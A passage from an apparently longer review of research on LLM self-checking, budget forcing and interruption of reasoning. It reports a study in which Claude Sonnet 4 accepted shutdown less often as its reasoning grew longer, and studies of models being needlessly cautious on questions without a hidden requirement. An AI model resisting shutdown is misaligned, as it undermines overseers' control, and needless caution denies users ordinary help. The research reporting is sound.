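| 3B, arithmetic | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, competition | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, arithmetic | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, competition | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

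Three rounds of review used five to six times as many tokens as a single answer and left accuracy unchanged in five of the six cases. Either the model changed almost nothing or its corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Most of the gap between review and fresh attempts therefore comes from the accuracy that fresh attempts would have gained with the same tokens. Forced Reflexion did somewhat worse. It never beat a single answer, and on competition problems it lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 66.7% to 63.3%.

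On arithmetic, the smallest model scored 74.0% with the original form of Reflexion and 71.3% with the forced version. But the model never judged its own answer incorrect in the original form, so the 74.0% is the accuracy of its first answers, without any retries. With the same prompts, the 3B model retried on 23% of the arithmetic problems and 69% of the competition problems.

### Choosing an answer or counting votes

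Differences between whole methods can have other explanations, such as how varied their answers are. Best-of-N allows a cleaner test. Mirzaei kept the eight answers the model had already written and changed only how one was selected. Either the model picked the answer it rated most likely to be correct, or a program picked the most common one.

Counting scored higher by 8.0 points on arithmetic and 11.3 on competition problems with the 1.5B model, and by 5.3 and 17.3 with the 3B model. On competition problems, the 3B model chose a right answer 52.0% of the time, while a single sampled answer was right 55.7% of the time. The smallest model picked whichever answer came first in about three-quarters of cases, so it was hardly comparing them.

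With the 7B model, the gap shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This larger model agreed with the majority more often than the smaller one did, differing on only 8 of the 150 arithmetic problems and 24 of the 150 competition problems. When they differed and one was right, it was usually the majority. These counts are small, however, and on the 109 competition problems for which every method produced a complete answer, the 7B model's choices beat voting with equal compute by 2.7 points.

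Larger models may well choose answers better than a vote does. Mirzaei cites research in which a model of about 7 billion parameters beat voting after it was trained as a verifier, so the weakness may lie more in untrained judgement than in self-checking itself. Mathematics also suits voting unusually well, because each problem has one right answer, which a critique can only keep or replace.

### Repeated mistakes in open-ended work

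In open-ended work, there is more for a critique to improve, but the model must also turn the critique into a better draft. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis tested this in *Illusions of reflection* (2025) with eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The models had to write four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test.

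On the first attempt, 59 of 256 questions (23%) were valid. The software then reported the failed questions to each model, and the model explained the failures, wrote itself advice and tried again. The pass rate rose to 44%.

That gain is weak evidence for self-review, because the models knew which questions to replace and the scoring kept every question that had already passed, so the result could not get worse. The failures are more informative. Of 120 first-round failures that the researchers sorted by type, 97 led to another failure of the same type. Writing out the lesson made little difference. When a retry failed, the models repeated their original kind of mistake 89% of the time if they had simply tried again, and about 84% of the time if they could see their own advice. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

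Some repetition would occur by chance if one kind of failure was very common. Also, the graders were three language models, any one of which could mark a question as failed, and their combined verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders. Even so, a model could explain an error fluently and still repeat it in the next draft.

### Asking about one specific requirement

The strongest evidence in favour of check prompts comes from tasks with a hidden flaw. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but involve plans that cannot work. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker must make to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel, and what the trips will cost. A model passes if it points out that the sand would run out of the funnel and declines to plan the trips.

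GLM-5.1, a Chinese model from 2026, avoided 25.9% of the traps without help. When it had to state in one sentence whether the task was physically feasible, and stop if it was not, it avoided 43.8%. The same check raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure from 13.4% to 32.1%.

Both models did better still with a looser instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements, with no prescribed steps. GLM-5.1 then avoided 57.4% of the traps and DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 42.5%. With the forced check, GLM-5.1 almost never missed the flaw completely, but it often mentioned the flaw and then planned the impossible task anyway. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rigid format produced a perfunctory verdict that did little to influence the rest of the answer.

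These prompts seem to work by getting models to use knowledge they already have, such as the fact that a funnel does not hold sand. The researchers took cases in which four models, including GLM-5.1, had noticed a flaw but complied with the request. When asked about the impossible premise alone, without the story and the numbers, each model judged it correctly in more than 90% of those cases.

But every request in this test contains a trap, so a model that declared every task impossible, with a suitable reason, would get a perfect score. The researchers also selected requests that had fooled strong models, so the gains are weak evidence of how often a premise check would help in everyday use.

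### What happens when there is no trap

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms, which a test made only of trap questions would miss. They wrote 100 pairs of short questions, in which the first has a hidden requirement and the second has a small edit that removes it. For example, someone who wants to wash a car must drive it to the car wash, even if it is nearby, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk. A model that always recommends driving would get the first question right without working out that the car has to be there.

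The researchers tried three prompts on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. They counted a prompt as successful if it widened the gap between how often a model chose the cautious option when it was necessary and when it was not. Only one of the 12 combinations did so reliably. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps or resources widened the gap by 4.1 points.

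Claude Opus 4.6 already chose correctly on every question with a hidden requirement, so no prompt could improve that half of its score. It was needlessly cautious on 18% of the other questions, and none of the prompts reliably changed that rate. GPT-5.4 missed the hidden requirement in about 8% of trials, and each prompt reduced that by only 0.4 points. Asking it to list conditions also made it needlessly cautious 4.9 points more often.

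A fourth prompt made the answers worse. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then chose the cautious option on 43% of the questions that did not call for it, up from 12%, and did no better on the questions that called for it.

This research also found some benefits. On a less tightly controlled set of 500 questions with free-form answers, a prompt to list conditions raised the share of trap questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 71.8% to 82.4%. The share for questions without a trap also rose, from 58.9% to 70.9%, which more caution alone would not explain. The same prompt lowered Llama 4 Scout's score on trap questions from 66.9% to 57.0%. The researchers put more weight on their 100 pairs because the paired versions in the larger set differ in more than the hidden requirement, and the automated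 grader had access to that requirement.

Even the strongest models can still benefit from such prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided only 44.5% of the traps in the test by Wu and colleagues. In cases where it had noticed a flaw but complied with the request anyway, a hint that the task might be impossible made it decline 60% of the time. Its perfect score on the shorter questions is probably partly due to their format, which offered two options and few distracting numbers.

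### What makes a check question useful

When a model gets a generic request to reconsider, it has to judge its whole answer without any new facts, and the wording often implies that something is wrong. The premise checks that helped GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave them a specific fact to check, which they could usually judge correctly once they considered it. These checks also came before the models had answered, so there was no finished answer to abandon.

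A useful question has to lead to different answers in different cases. The answer to "Does the car need to be there?" is yes for washing a car and no for buying a gift card. The prompt to imagine that a resource is missing is also specific, but it pushes the model towards caution in both cases.

A model's starting accuracy limits how much even a good question can help. GLM-5.1 fell for three-quarters of the traps, so it had a lot of room to improve, while Claude Opus 4.6 had none on the paired trap questions. A pilot of a premise check should also include cases with no flaw, to reveal false alarms.

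The experiments with generic review prompts used models from 2023 to 2025, so the effects may differ in size on newer models. The nearest comparison among the 2026 results is the instruction to think step by step, which changed the gap by no more than 1.3 points for any of the four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide recommends explicit acceptance criteria for coding agents. These criteria can give a model something definite to check, much as the premise questions did.

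## Does making a model think longer improve its answers?

Making a model reason a little past the point where it would first have stopped often improves its accuracy, but making it continue much longer can leave it less accurate than if it had stopped there. Most of the evidence comes from small reasoning models solving mathematics problems, and the point at which more reasoning starts to reduce accuracy differs between models and tasks.

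### How budget forcing works

Budget forcing uses software to control when a model stops reasoning. The software either replaces the model's end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" to prolong the reasoning or inserts the marker early to end it.

After the software adds "Wait", the model often goes over its work again. If the model tries to stop again, the software can add another "Wait", up to a number of times set by the developer. To cut the reasoning short, the software counts tokens and inserts the end-of-thinking marker when the model reaches its limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". The model must then answer from what it has worked out so far.

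Asking in the prompt for a certain length is less reliable. Muennighoff and colleagues tried stating a token limit in the prompt, but their model could not count tokens well enough to keep to it. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote longer steps, so the total number of tokens hardly changed.

Cutting off a model's thinking can raise accuracy slightly, because a model stuck in a loop never gives an answer and a forced guess is sometimes right. With a cap of about 30,000 tokens, one model got two more answers right out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two more out of 500 on MATH-500.

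### What the first experiments found

In January 2025, the rise from 50% to 57% on the AIME 2024 competition made "Wait" look like an easy way to get better answers. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues noted that suppressing the closing marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop. They also tested whether the word mattered by making the model continue twice with other words or no added word.

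| What the software did | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Removed the marker, added no word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" did best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one competition problem. All three words gained four questions on GPQA Diamond, and none improved the score on MATH-500. Making the model continue without any word lowered two of the three scores, so some cue seems to be necessary, but the differences are too small to support much more than that.

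*Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested budget forcing with other model families, with models without reasoning training, and with words other than "Wait". Budget forcing helped in some cases but not in others, so a developer can't assume that a gain with one model will carry over to another.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

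The published gains came from extending a model's thinking a few times. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended it many more times, adding another "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of its large reasoning model R1 (a process called distillation).

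On the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% without intervention, using an average of 385 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy rose to 87.3% as the reasoning grew to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by about 16,000 tokens, about 12 points lower than without intervention. For all three models, accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, though it peaked at different lengths.

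This rise and then fall in accuracy shows that the effect of each "Wait" changes as more are added. Accuracy could not follow this pattern if the recovery and disruption rates were constant, as they are in the theory by Yang and colleagues. Early extensions must correct more answers than they spoil, and later ones must do the reverse.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also reports early gains from forced thinking, followed by lower accuracy and unstable behaviour, in two distilled DeepSeek models on five reasoning tasks. Its alternative, Min-Seek, changes how the model stores its earlier reasoning before each new round of thought, and it kept accuracy much steadier as the number of rounds grew. Part of the decline may therefore come from how a model handles very long text, in which case better engineering could reduce it.

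### Why longer thinking might scatter the answers

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the spread of a model's answers. Suppose the right answer to each of two questions is 100, and anything from 99 to 101 counts as correct. If someone asks the model either question many times, its answers form a bell curve. For the first question, the curve is centred on 103, so the model is usually a little wrong. For the second, it is centred on 100. The table shows how often an answer counts as correct as each curve gets wider.

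| Spread of answers (standard deviation) | Centred on 103 | Centred on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 68% |
| 3 | 16% | 26% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% |

When the model is usually wrong, a wider spread of answers helps at first because some land on the right one by luck. If the spread keeps growing, few answers land near the right one. When the model is usually right, any extra spread lowers accuracy.

The paper's own version gives partial credit for near misses, using a second bell curve centred on the right answer. Let g be the distance between the centres of the two curves and V the sum of their variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). The average credit is then proportional to

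(1/√V) · exp(−g²/(2V))

As V grows, the exponential term rises because more answers reach the right one, and 1/√V falls because the answers also cover more wrong ones. The two effects balance at V = g², where the average credit is highest. If g is zero, the smallest spread is best.

To test whether longer thinking widens the spread, the researchers sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. If they used natural logarithms, 2.79 is the entropy of a random choice among about 16 equally likely answers. On MATH-500, accuracy improved by about 1.5 points as entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12. Entropy then rose to 3.0, and accuracy fell to 78.3%, about five points below where it started.

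These measurements fit the later decline well, since a model that gives a different answer each time can't be right very often, but they explain the early gain less convincingly. The model already got 82% of the arithmetic problems right, so on most of them more variation alone should have done harm. An arithmetic problem also has many possible wrong answers, so random variation would seldom produce the right one. Genuine corrections seem at least as likely to explain the five-point gain. A user would still have received more right answers, even though Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains largely an illusion.

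Comparing the model's most common answer before and after a "Wait" is one way that would show whether longer thinking improves its reasoning or only spreads its answers more widely around the same centre. Better reasoning would make the most common answer right more often, while a wider spread alone would leave it unchanged.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Ghosal and colleagues also compared forced thinking with separate attempts, using a budget of 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem for each method. The smallest model either kept extending one chain of thought or solved the problem from scratch many times and took the most common answer. The budget covers about 40 attempts at 385 tokens each. Compared with a single normal attempt, extending the chain lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, while taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1.

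The paper describes the difference as "up to 22% higher accuracy", meaning 22 percentage points, from about 70% to about 92%. The relative increase is about 31%. The abstract gives the figure as "up to 20%".

Voting also beat self-review when Mirzaei compared the two with the same token budget. But that budget was 16,000 tokens for school arithmetic, a setting where forced thinking performs at its worst. The same model reached 87.3% with 1,100 tokens, and voting used nearly 15 times as many to gain another five points. A developer who wants one or two extensions should compare them with two or three fresh attempts.

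Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion about long and short attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting among up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could not match their own model with budget forcing. But their model had extra training on worked reasoning that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lacked, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of "Wait" itself.

*The Sequential Edge* is a stronger challenge because it compares sequential and parallel reasoning at matched compute. Across five open models and three benchmarks, chains that built on earlier attempts beat independent attempts with a vote in 95.6% of configurations. The results may conflict because "sequential" reasoning covers different procedures. Asking a model to build on a complete earlier attempt gives it a clearer task than adding one word when it tries to stop. The number of rounds also matters, since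 the harm Ghosal and colleagues measured grew with length.

### Training a better "Wait"

If the cue matters, a better one might produce better second looks. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) trained one in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They added a new token to the vocabulary of the same three distilled DeepSeek models and left everything else unchanged. A model represents each token by a list of numbers. They started with the list for "Wait" and adjusted it by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers in the required format. Training took about five days per model on eight high-end graphics processors.

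With two forced continuations and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the smallest model's accuracy on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K rose from 78.4% to 79.7% with "Wait" and to 82.6% with the learned token. The next table shows the results with three continuations and a slightly higher limit, and includes the prompt "Critique your previous step and try again".

| Model | Not forced | "Critique…" | "Wait" | Learned token |
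|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, 1.5B | 78.1% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen-based, 7B | 88.8% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-based, 8B | 78.4% | 77.8% | 84.9% | 93.8% |

Telling the models to criticise themselves was no better than leaving them alone, and it lowered the smallest model's score by two points. "Wait" helped all three models, perhaps partly because it interrupts a model without implying that its last step was wrong.

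In one example, the smallest model had to work out a farmer's weekly income from 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen. It first answered $7,938. After the learned token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the right answer, $294. In the run with two continuations, about 7% of the answers were right with the token and wrong without it, and about 3% were the other way round. By these rounded figures, the token corrected about a third of the failures and spoiled about 4% of the successes. At those rates, the token improves accuracy overall if the model fails on more than roughly 11% of the problems, and this model failed on nearly 22%.

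The learned token helped little on harder problems. The two Qwen-based models showed no clear improvement on the 2024 or 2025 AIME problems. The Llama-based model improved from 35.7% to 41.3% on the 2024 problems but hardly improved on the 2025 ones. Ringel and colleagues found that the token helped only where a plain "Wait" already did, so they suggest trying the plain word before training a token.

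Their study also shows how a grading program can distort such results. Under a strict rule that accepted only answers in the required box, "Wait" seemed to lower the smallest model's score on the arithmetic problems from 66.0% to 62.9% and the learned token seemed to raise it to 80.9%. A second language model then checked the answers that the strict program could not read. By this fairer count, "Wait" raised the score by 2 points and the learned token raised it by 6. The strict scores were distorted because the model left out the box more often with "Wait" and less often with the learned token.

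### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

All these experiments used small models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models, including some of the strongest of mid-2025, on tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of long reasoning. In one set of runs, they asked for more or less reasoning through the prompt or the model's settings. In the other, they asked each question five times without mentioning length and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones.

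The simplest task was counting. In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and you have to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When irrelevant computer code replaced the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In the transcripts, models try to use every piece of information in the question, and longer reasoning gives them more opportunities to do so.

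OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring such distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled well-known problems. One question began like the birthday paradox, a probability puzzle about people in a room who share a birthday, and then asked only how many rooms there were. Models recognised the puzzle and started on its complicated solution. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, probably because these made the puzzle harder to recognise.

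In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was by far the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but less useful predictors. Showing the models examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected this, because they could check their theories against real data, which extra reasoning alone did not provide.

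The models also tried zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a long list of clues to work out who stands where, eats what and so on. When the models chose their own length, longer responses were less accurate for all three models the paper examines in detail: Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. In the shortest responses, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they kept testing new possibilities and doubting their earlier deductions. When the researchers set the length, the results were mixed. With longer responses, DeepSeek R1 got worse, Claude Opus 4 got worse and then recovered, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles.

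If a model's longer responses to a question are less accurate than its shorter ones, length may not be the cause. A model that makes a mistake needs more tokens to correct it, so mistakes can also cause length. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected this when their model did better on chains that happened to be short than on long ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on counting questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% in this kind of comparison, but the drop didn't appear when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Claude Opus 4's declines on the counting tasks are better evidence that length causes errors, because they also appeared when the researchers controlled the length.

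*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also includes a test of whether AI models accept being shut down. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as the model reasoned for longer. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. The researchers highlighted this test because its trends were clear, while most of their other safety questions showed weak or noisy trends.

Gema and colleagues built their tasks to make long reasoning fail, so the results can't show how often it fails in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant details in the questions, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

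### How often a recheck corrects anything

Reasoning models often check their work without being told to. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted these checks in the mathematics transcripts of four open models: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-5 labelled each step, counting it as reflection if the model being studied commented on its own reasoning. Each reflection was either a "rethink", which changes the approach, or a "recheck", which goes over an earlier result.

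In many cases, reflection made up about a third or more of all steps. The proportion was highest on MATH-500, the easiest test in that count, so reflection was not concentrated on hard problems. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed what the model had already written.

A check that usually confirms a result may still be worth making because it can occasionally catch an error. To measure the value of the rechecks, the researchers suppressed them. A small classifier identified sentences in which a model was about to recheck something, and the software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking and that the model should go on.

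They also tried a selective version. They collected about 10,000 earlier rechecks by the same model and had GPT-5 label each as necessary or unnecessary. When the model began a new recheck, a search program found the 30 most similar cases. The software intervened only if more than 80% of those had been labeled unnecessary. It did not intervene in rethinking. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests.

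| Model | Left alone | All rechecks suppressed | Selected rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

Suppressing every recheck shortened the reasoning by 11% to 13% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, evidently because a few of the rechecks had been catching mistakes. The selective version used 8% to 9% fewer tokens. It slightly raised two models' scores and slightly lowered the third's, though changes this small could be due to chance. The abstract gives a saving of up to 20.3%, but in the detailed results that figure is for suppressing every recheck. The selective version saved at most 16.8% on any test.

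The share of useless rechecks also depends on the problems. Among the 10,000 collected cases, which came from a different set of competition problems, GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary, two to six times the share in the main count. That doesn't justify switching rechecking off in general, but it supports judging each case by its history.

The wording of the inserted sentence also mattered. A firm instruction to move on usually worked, but a vague "No need to check" often led the model to start checking again, sometimes in a loop. The researchers therefore made the software wait three steps before intervening again.

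According to these counts, a model may already spend a large part of its reasoning on checks, most of which find no mistakes. If a blanket prompt to verify adds more checks of the same kind, they will probably find even fewer, because the model has already had several chances to notice them.

### Banning the word "Wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a blunter method to test whether models need these hesitations at all. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for a model to write "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "however", "check" and about a dozen similar words. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score that determines how likely it is to come next. NoWait sets the scores of the banned words so low that the model picks something else.

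| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Accuracy in these three mathematics competitions went up about as often as it went down. The paper's main result is that NoWait shortened reasoning by "up to 27%–51%" in five model series. Reductions on individual tests ranged from 13% to 60%, and the largest was in a model that reasons about images.

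That model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, also lost the most accuracy in the main results. On EMMA-mini, a hard test of reasoning about images, it used 60% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Over four image tests, it lost an average of 3.4 points. QvQ-72B-Preview, a larger image model, lost between 0.1 and 4 points on the same tests.

Smaller distilled models lost more points on difficult mathematics. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters did about as well as Qwen3-32B on the easiest competition, but their losses grew with difficulty, to more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned to reason by copying transcripts full of such words, and that removing the words breaks the structure they depend on. Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was more robust, though its larger size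 might also be part of the reason.

This matters for the experiments with "Wait", because Ghosal, Metel, Ringel and their colleagues all used distilled models. If these models are unusually sensitive to such words, adding "Wait" may affect them more than it would affect a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues also used a model trained on another model's transcripts, and they left open how adding "Wait" would affect models trained by reinforcement learning.

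NoWait did not stop models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still made two brief checks without the banned words, whereas its normal solution derived essentially the same result five times. The researchers counted any response as wrong if its reasoning reached 32,768 tokens, so some of the gains may have come from shorter responses finishing within the limit. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) also caution in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that a shorter chain of thought may show only that the model stopped sooner, not that it reasoned more efficiently.

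### When longer reasoning helps, and who sets its length

None of this means that models would do better without reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt meant to make models skip it, QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 73% to 47%, and Qwen3-32B's from 81% to 25%. Long and colleagues cite earlier work in which stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a first answer appeared shortened its reasoning by 30% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. Even on the tasks that Gema and colleagues designed to cause trouble, o3 gained from more reasoning when the distractions were pieces of code.

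Reasoning helps most when a problem needs many dependent steps and the model has not finished them. Forced extension makes the model continue after it has reached an answer and tried to stop. Whether this helps depends on how often the model stops too soon, which varies by task, and a fixed number of extensions does not adjust for that.

Some developers now let the model decide when and how much to think. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking, and it is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, a November 2026 model. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Adaptive thinking*, it suits workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, as well as long agent tasks in which some steps need more thought than others. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also offers Claude models, and its own *Adaptive thinking* states that the method "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed token budget. This is a seller's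 claim, made without figures, but it is what one would expect if the best length of thinking varies between tasks.

Developers still choose an effort level, which affects more than the length of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that it also influences how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how long it works before checking in with the user. At higher effort, Claude runs more tests and double-checks more of its work. A team that always sets high effort is therefore asking for more verification on every task, although the model still decides what to verify. Standing instructions to verify everything remove some of that discretion.

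## What happens when a model is interrupted while it reasons?

An interruption can make a reasoning model get an answer wrong that it would otherwise have got right. How much accuracy falls depends on the interruption's content, its timing and the model. Models usually recover from a stray sentence in their reasoning, but they do worse when someone tells them to hurry on a hard problem or changes the problem late. In one experiment, prompting models to reflect every five steps lowered one model's accuracy by ten points but hardly affected others, partly because some finished before the prompt was due.

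### Three kinds of interruption

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of interruption in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in October 2025. A hard interruption ends the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, as budget forcing does when it cuts a model off. A soft interruption tells the model to hurry but lets it keep reasoning. An update changes the problem while the model is working on it.

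The researchers first let each model solve a problem undisturbed and recorded its reasoning. They then cut the record at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, added the interruption and let the model continue. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The main models were Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2, all open models from 2025.

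The study leaves out the strongest commercial models because their developers do not let outsiders edit the reasoning. Instead, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's hidden reasoning and had it reason in its visible answer. The model showed the same kinds of failure, but it performed far below its normal level, so this is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

The researchers tested whether it helps to let a model finish its current thought before interrupting it. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics, they moved each hard interruption or update to the nearest paragraph break, which made no significant difference.

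### Stopping a model and demanding an answer

Models generally answered more accurately when they had completed more of their reasoning before a hard interruption. Interruptions reduced accuracy most on problems of medium difficulty. On the AIME problems that needed the least reasoning, stopping the three main models early made almost no difference, and on those that needed the most, the models often failed even when they weren't interrupted.

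Models sometimes kept reasoning after their reasoning section was closed. On hard problems, an early stop sometimes made the final answer ten times as long as usual because the model continued reasoning there. When the software made a model start writing code immediately, the model reasoned in the code's comments. Counting only the tokens in the reasoning section would therefore overestimate how many tokens the interruption saved.

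A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. When it was forced to give a woman's age in an arithmetic puzzle, it answered 12, then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 24.

Interrupting a model does less harm when the software waits for a usable answer. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), the software ended a model's reasoning only after accepting an intermediate answer. The average time per question fell from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, while the number of correct answers fell from 654 to 652 out of 768. The software cut short 369 runs. It accepted a wrong answer in 25 of them, but in 23 of those the model would still have been wrong if it had continued.

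### Telling a model to hurry

When asked to hurry, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b generally wrote less, while Magistral's output length changed little. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on the AIME and programming problems. Much of the loss came from runs where the model stopped reasoning almost immediately. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", which they define as ending reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b panicked.

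| Share of reasoning completed | AIME | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The panic rate was higher for gpt-oss-120b (52.8%) than for the smaller version (30.7%). Qwen3-8B panicked in only 3.8% of AIME runs when the request came 30% of the way through. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the damage panic explains. It attributes up to 80% of the lost performance to panic in one passage, and more than 90% of the new errors in another.

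A request to hurry can spoil nearly finished work. In one example, the problem asked for the probability that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. gpt-oss had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws won a prize, and that only one of those won the grand prize. After the request to hurry, it went straight to its answer and repeated the count correctly, but wrote the probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115, an error that a brief check of the last line would have caught.

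A late request can also lengthen the output it was meant to shorten. When the message came 90% of the way through, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they were about to finish and used extra tokens to respond to the request.

### Changing the problem midway

For the third kind of interruption, the researchers altered each problem and then sent a correction that restored the original, so a model could reach the right answer only by using the correction. To rule out models remembering the published answers, the researchers also gave them the altered problems without any correction. The models almost never gave the original answers in that case.

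Corrections did more harm the later they came, reducing performance by up to 60%. Models often expressed doubt that the correction was genuine and kept solving the original problem, even though they had been instructed to expect updates. In one programming problem, the correction raised the minimum jury score from 0 to 1. The model identified the conflict but kept returning to the original wording.

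Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. They used GPT-5 to classify the failures, and it labeled roughly 80% of the errors that followed updates at the 30% point as self-doubt. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 50. gpt-oss-20b was much less prone to self-doubt than the other two models.

After the correction, the software added a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that the update came from the user and that the reasoning now had to change. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and the programming problems. Continuing from the interrupted reasoning also usually took fewer tokens than starting again. But some doubt about a sudden change is reasonable, and a model that trusted any text labelled as coming from the user would be easy to mislead.

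Models that search for information can have a related problem. In *SteerSearch*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) sent follow-up questions to small models during a search. In one case, a model was trying to identify a basketball player's team when the user asked how many countries the team had played in. A model trained only on uninterrupted searches often found the evidence for the new question but still answered the old one.

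Training on interrupted searches raised average accuracy on such tasks from 11.1% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.6% to 44.6% for Qwen3-4B. Neither model's average score on ordinary single questions fell. Models may therefore struggle with updates partly because the tasks they train on never change midway.

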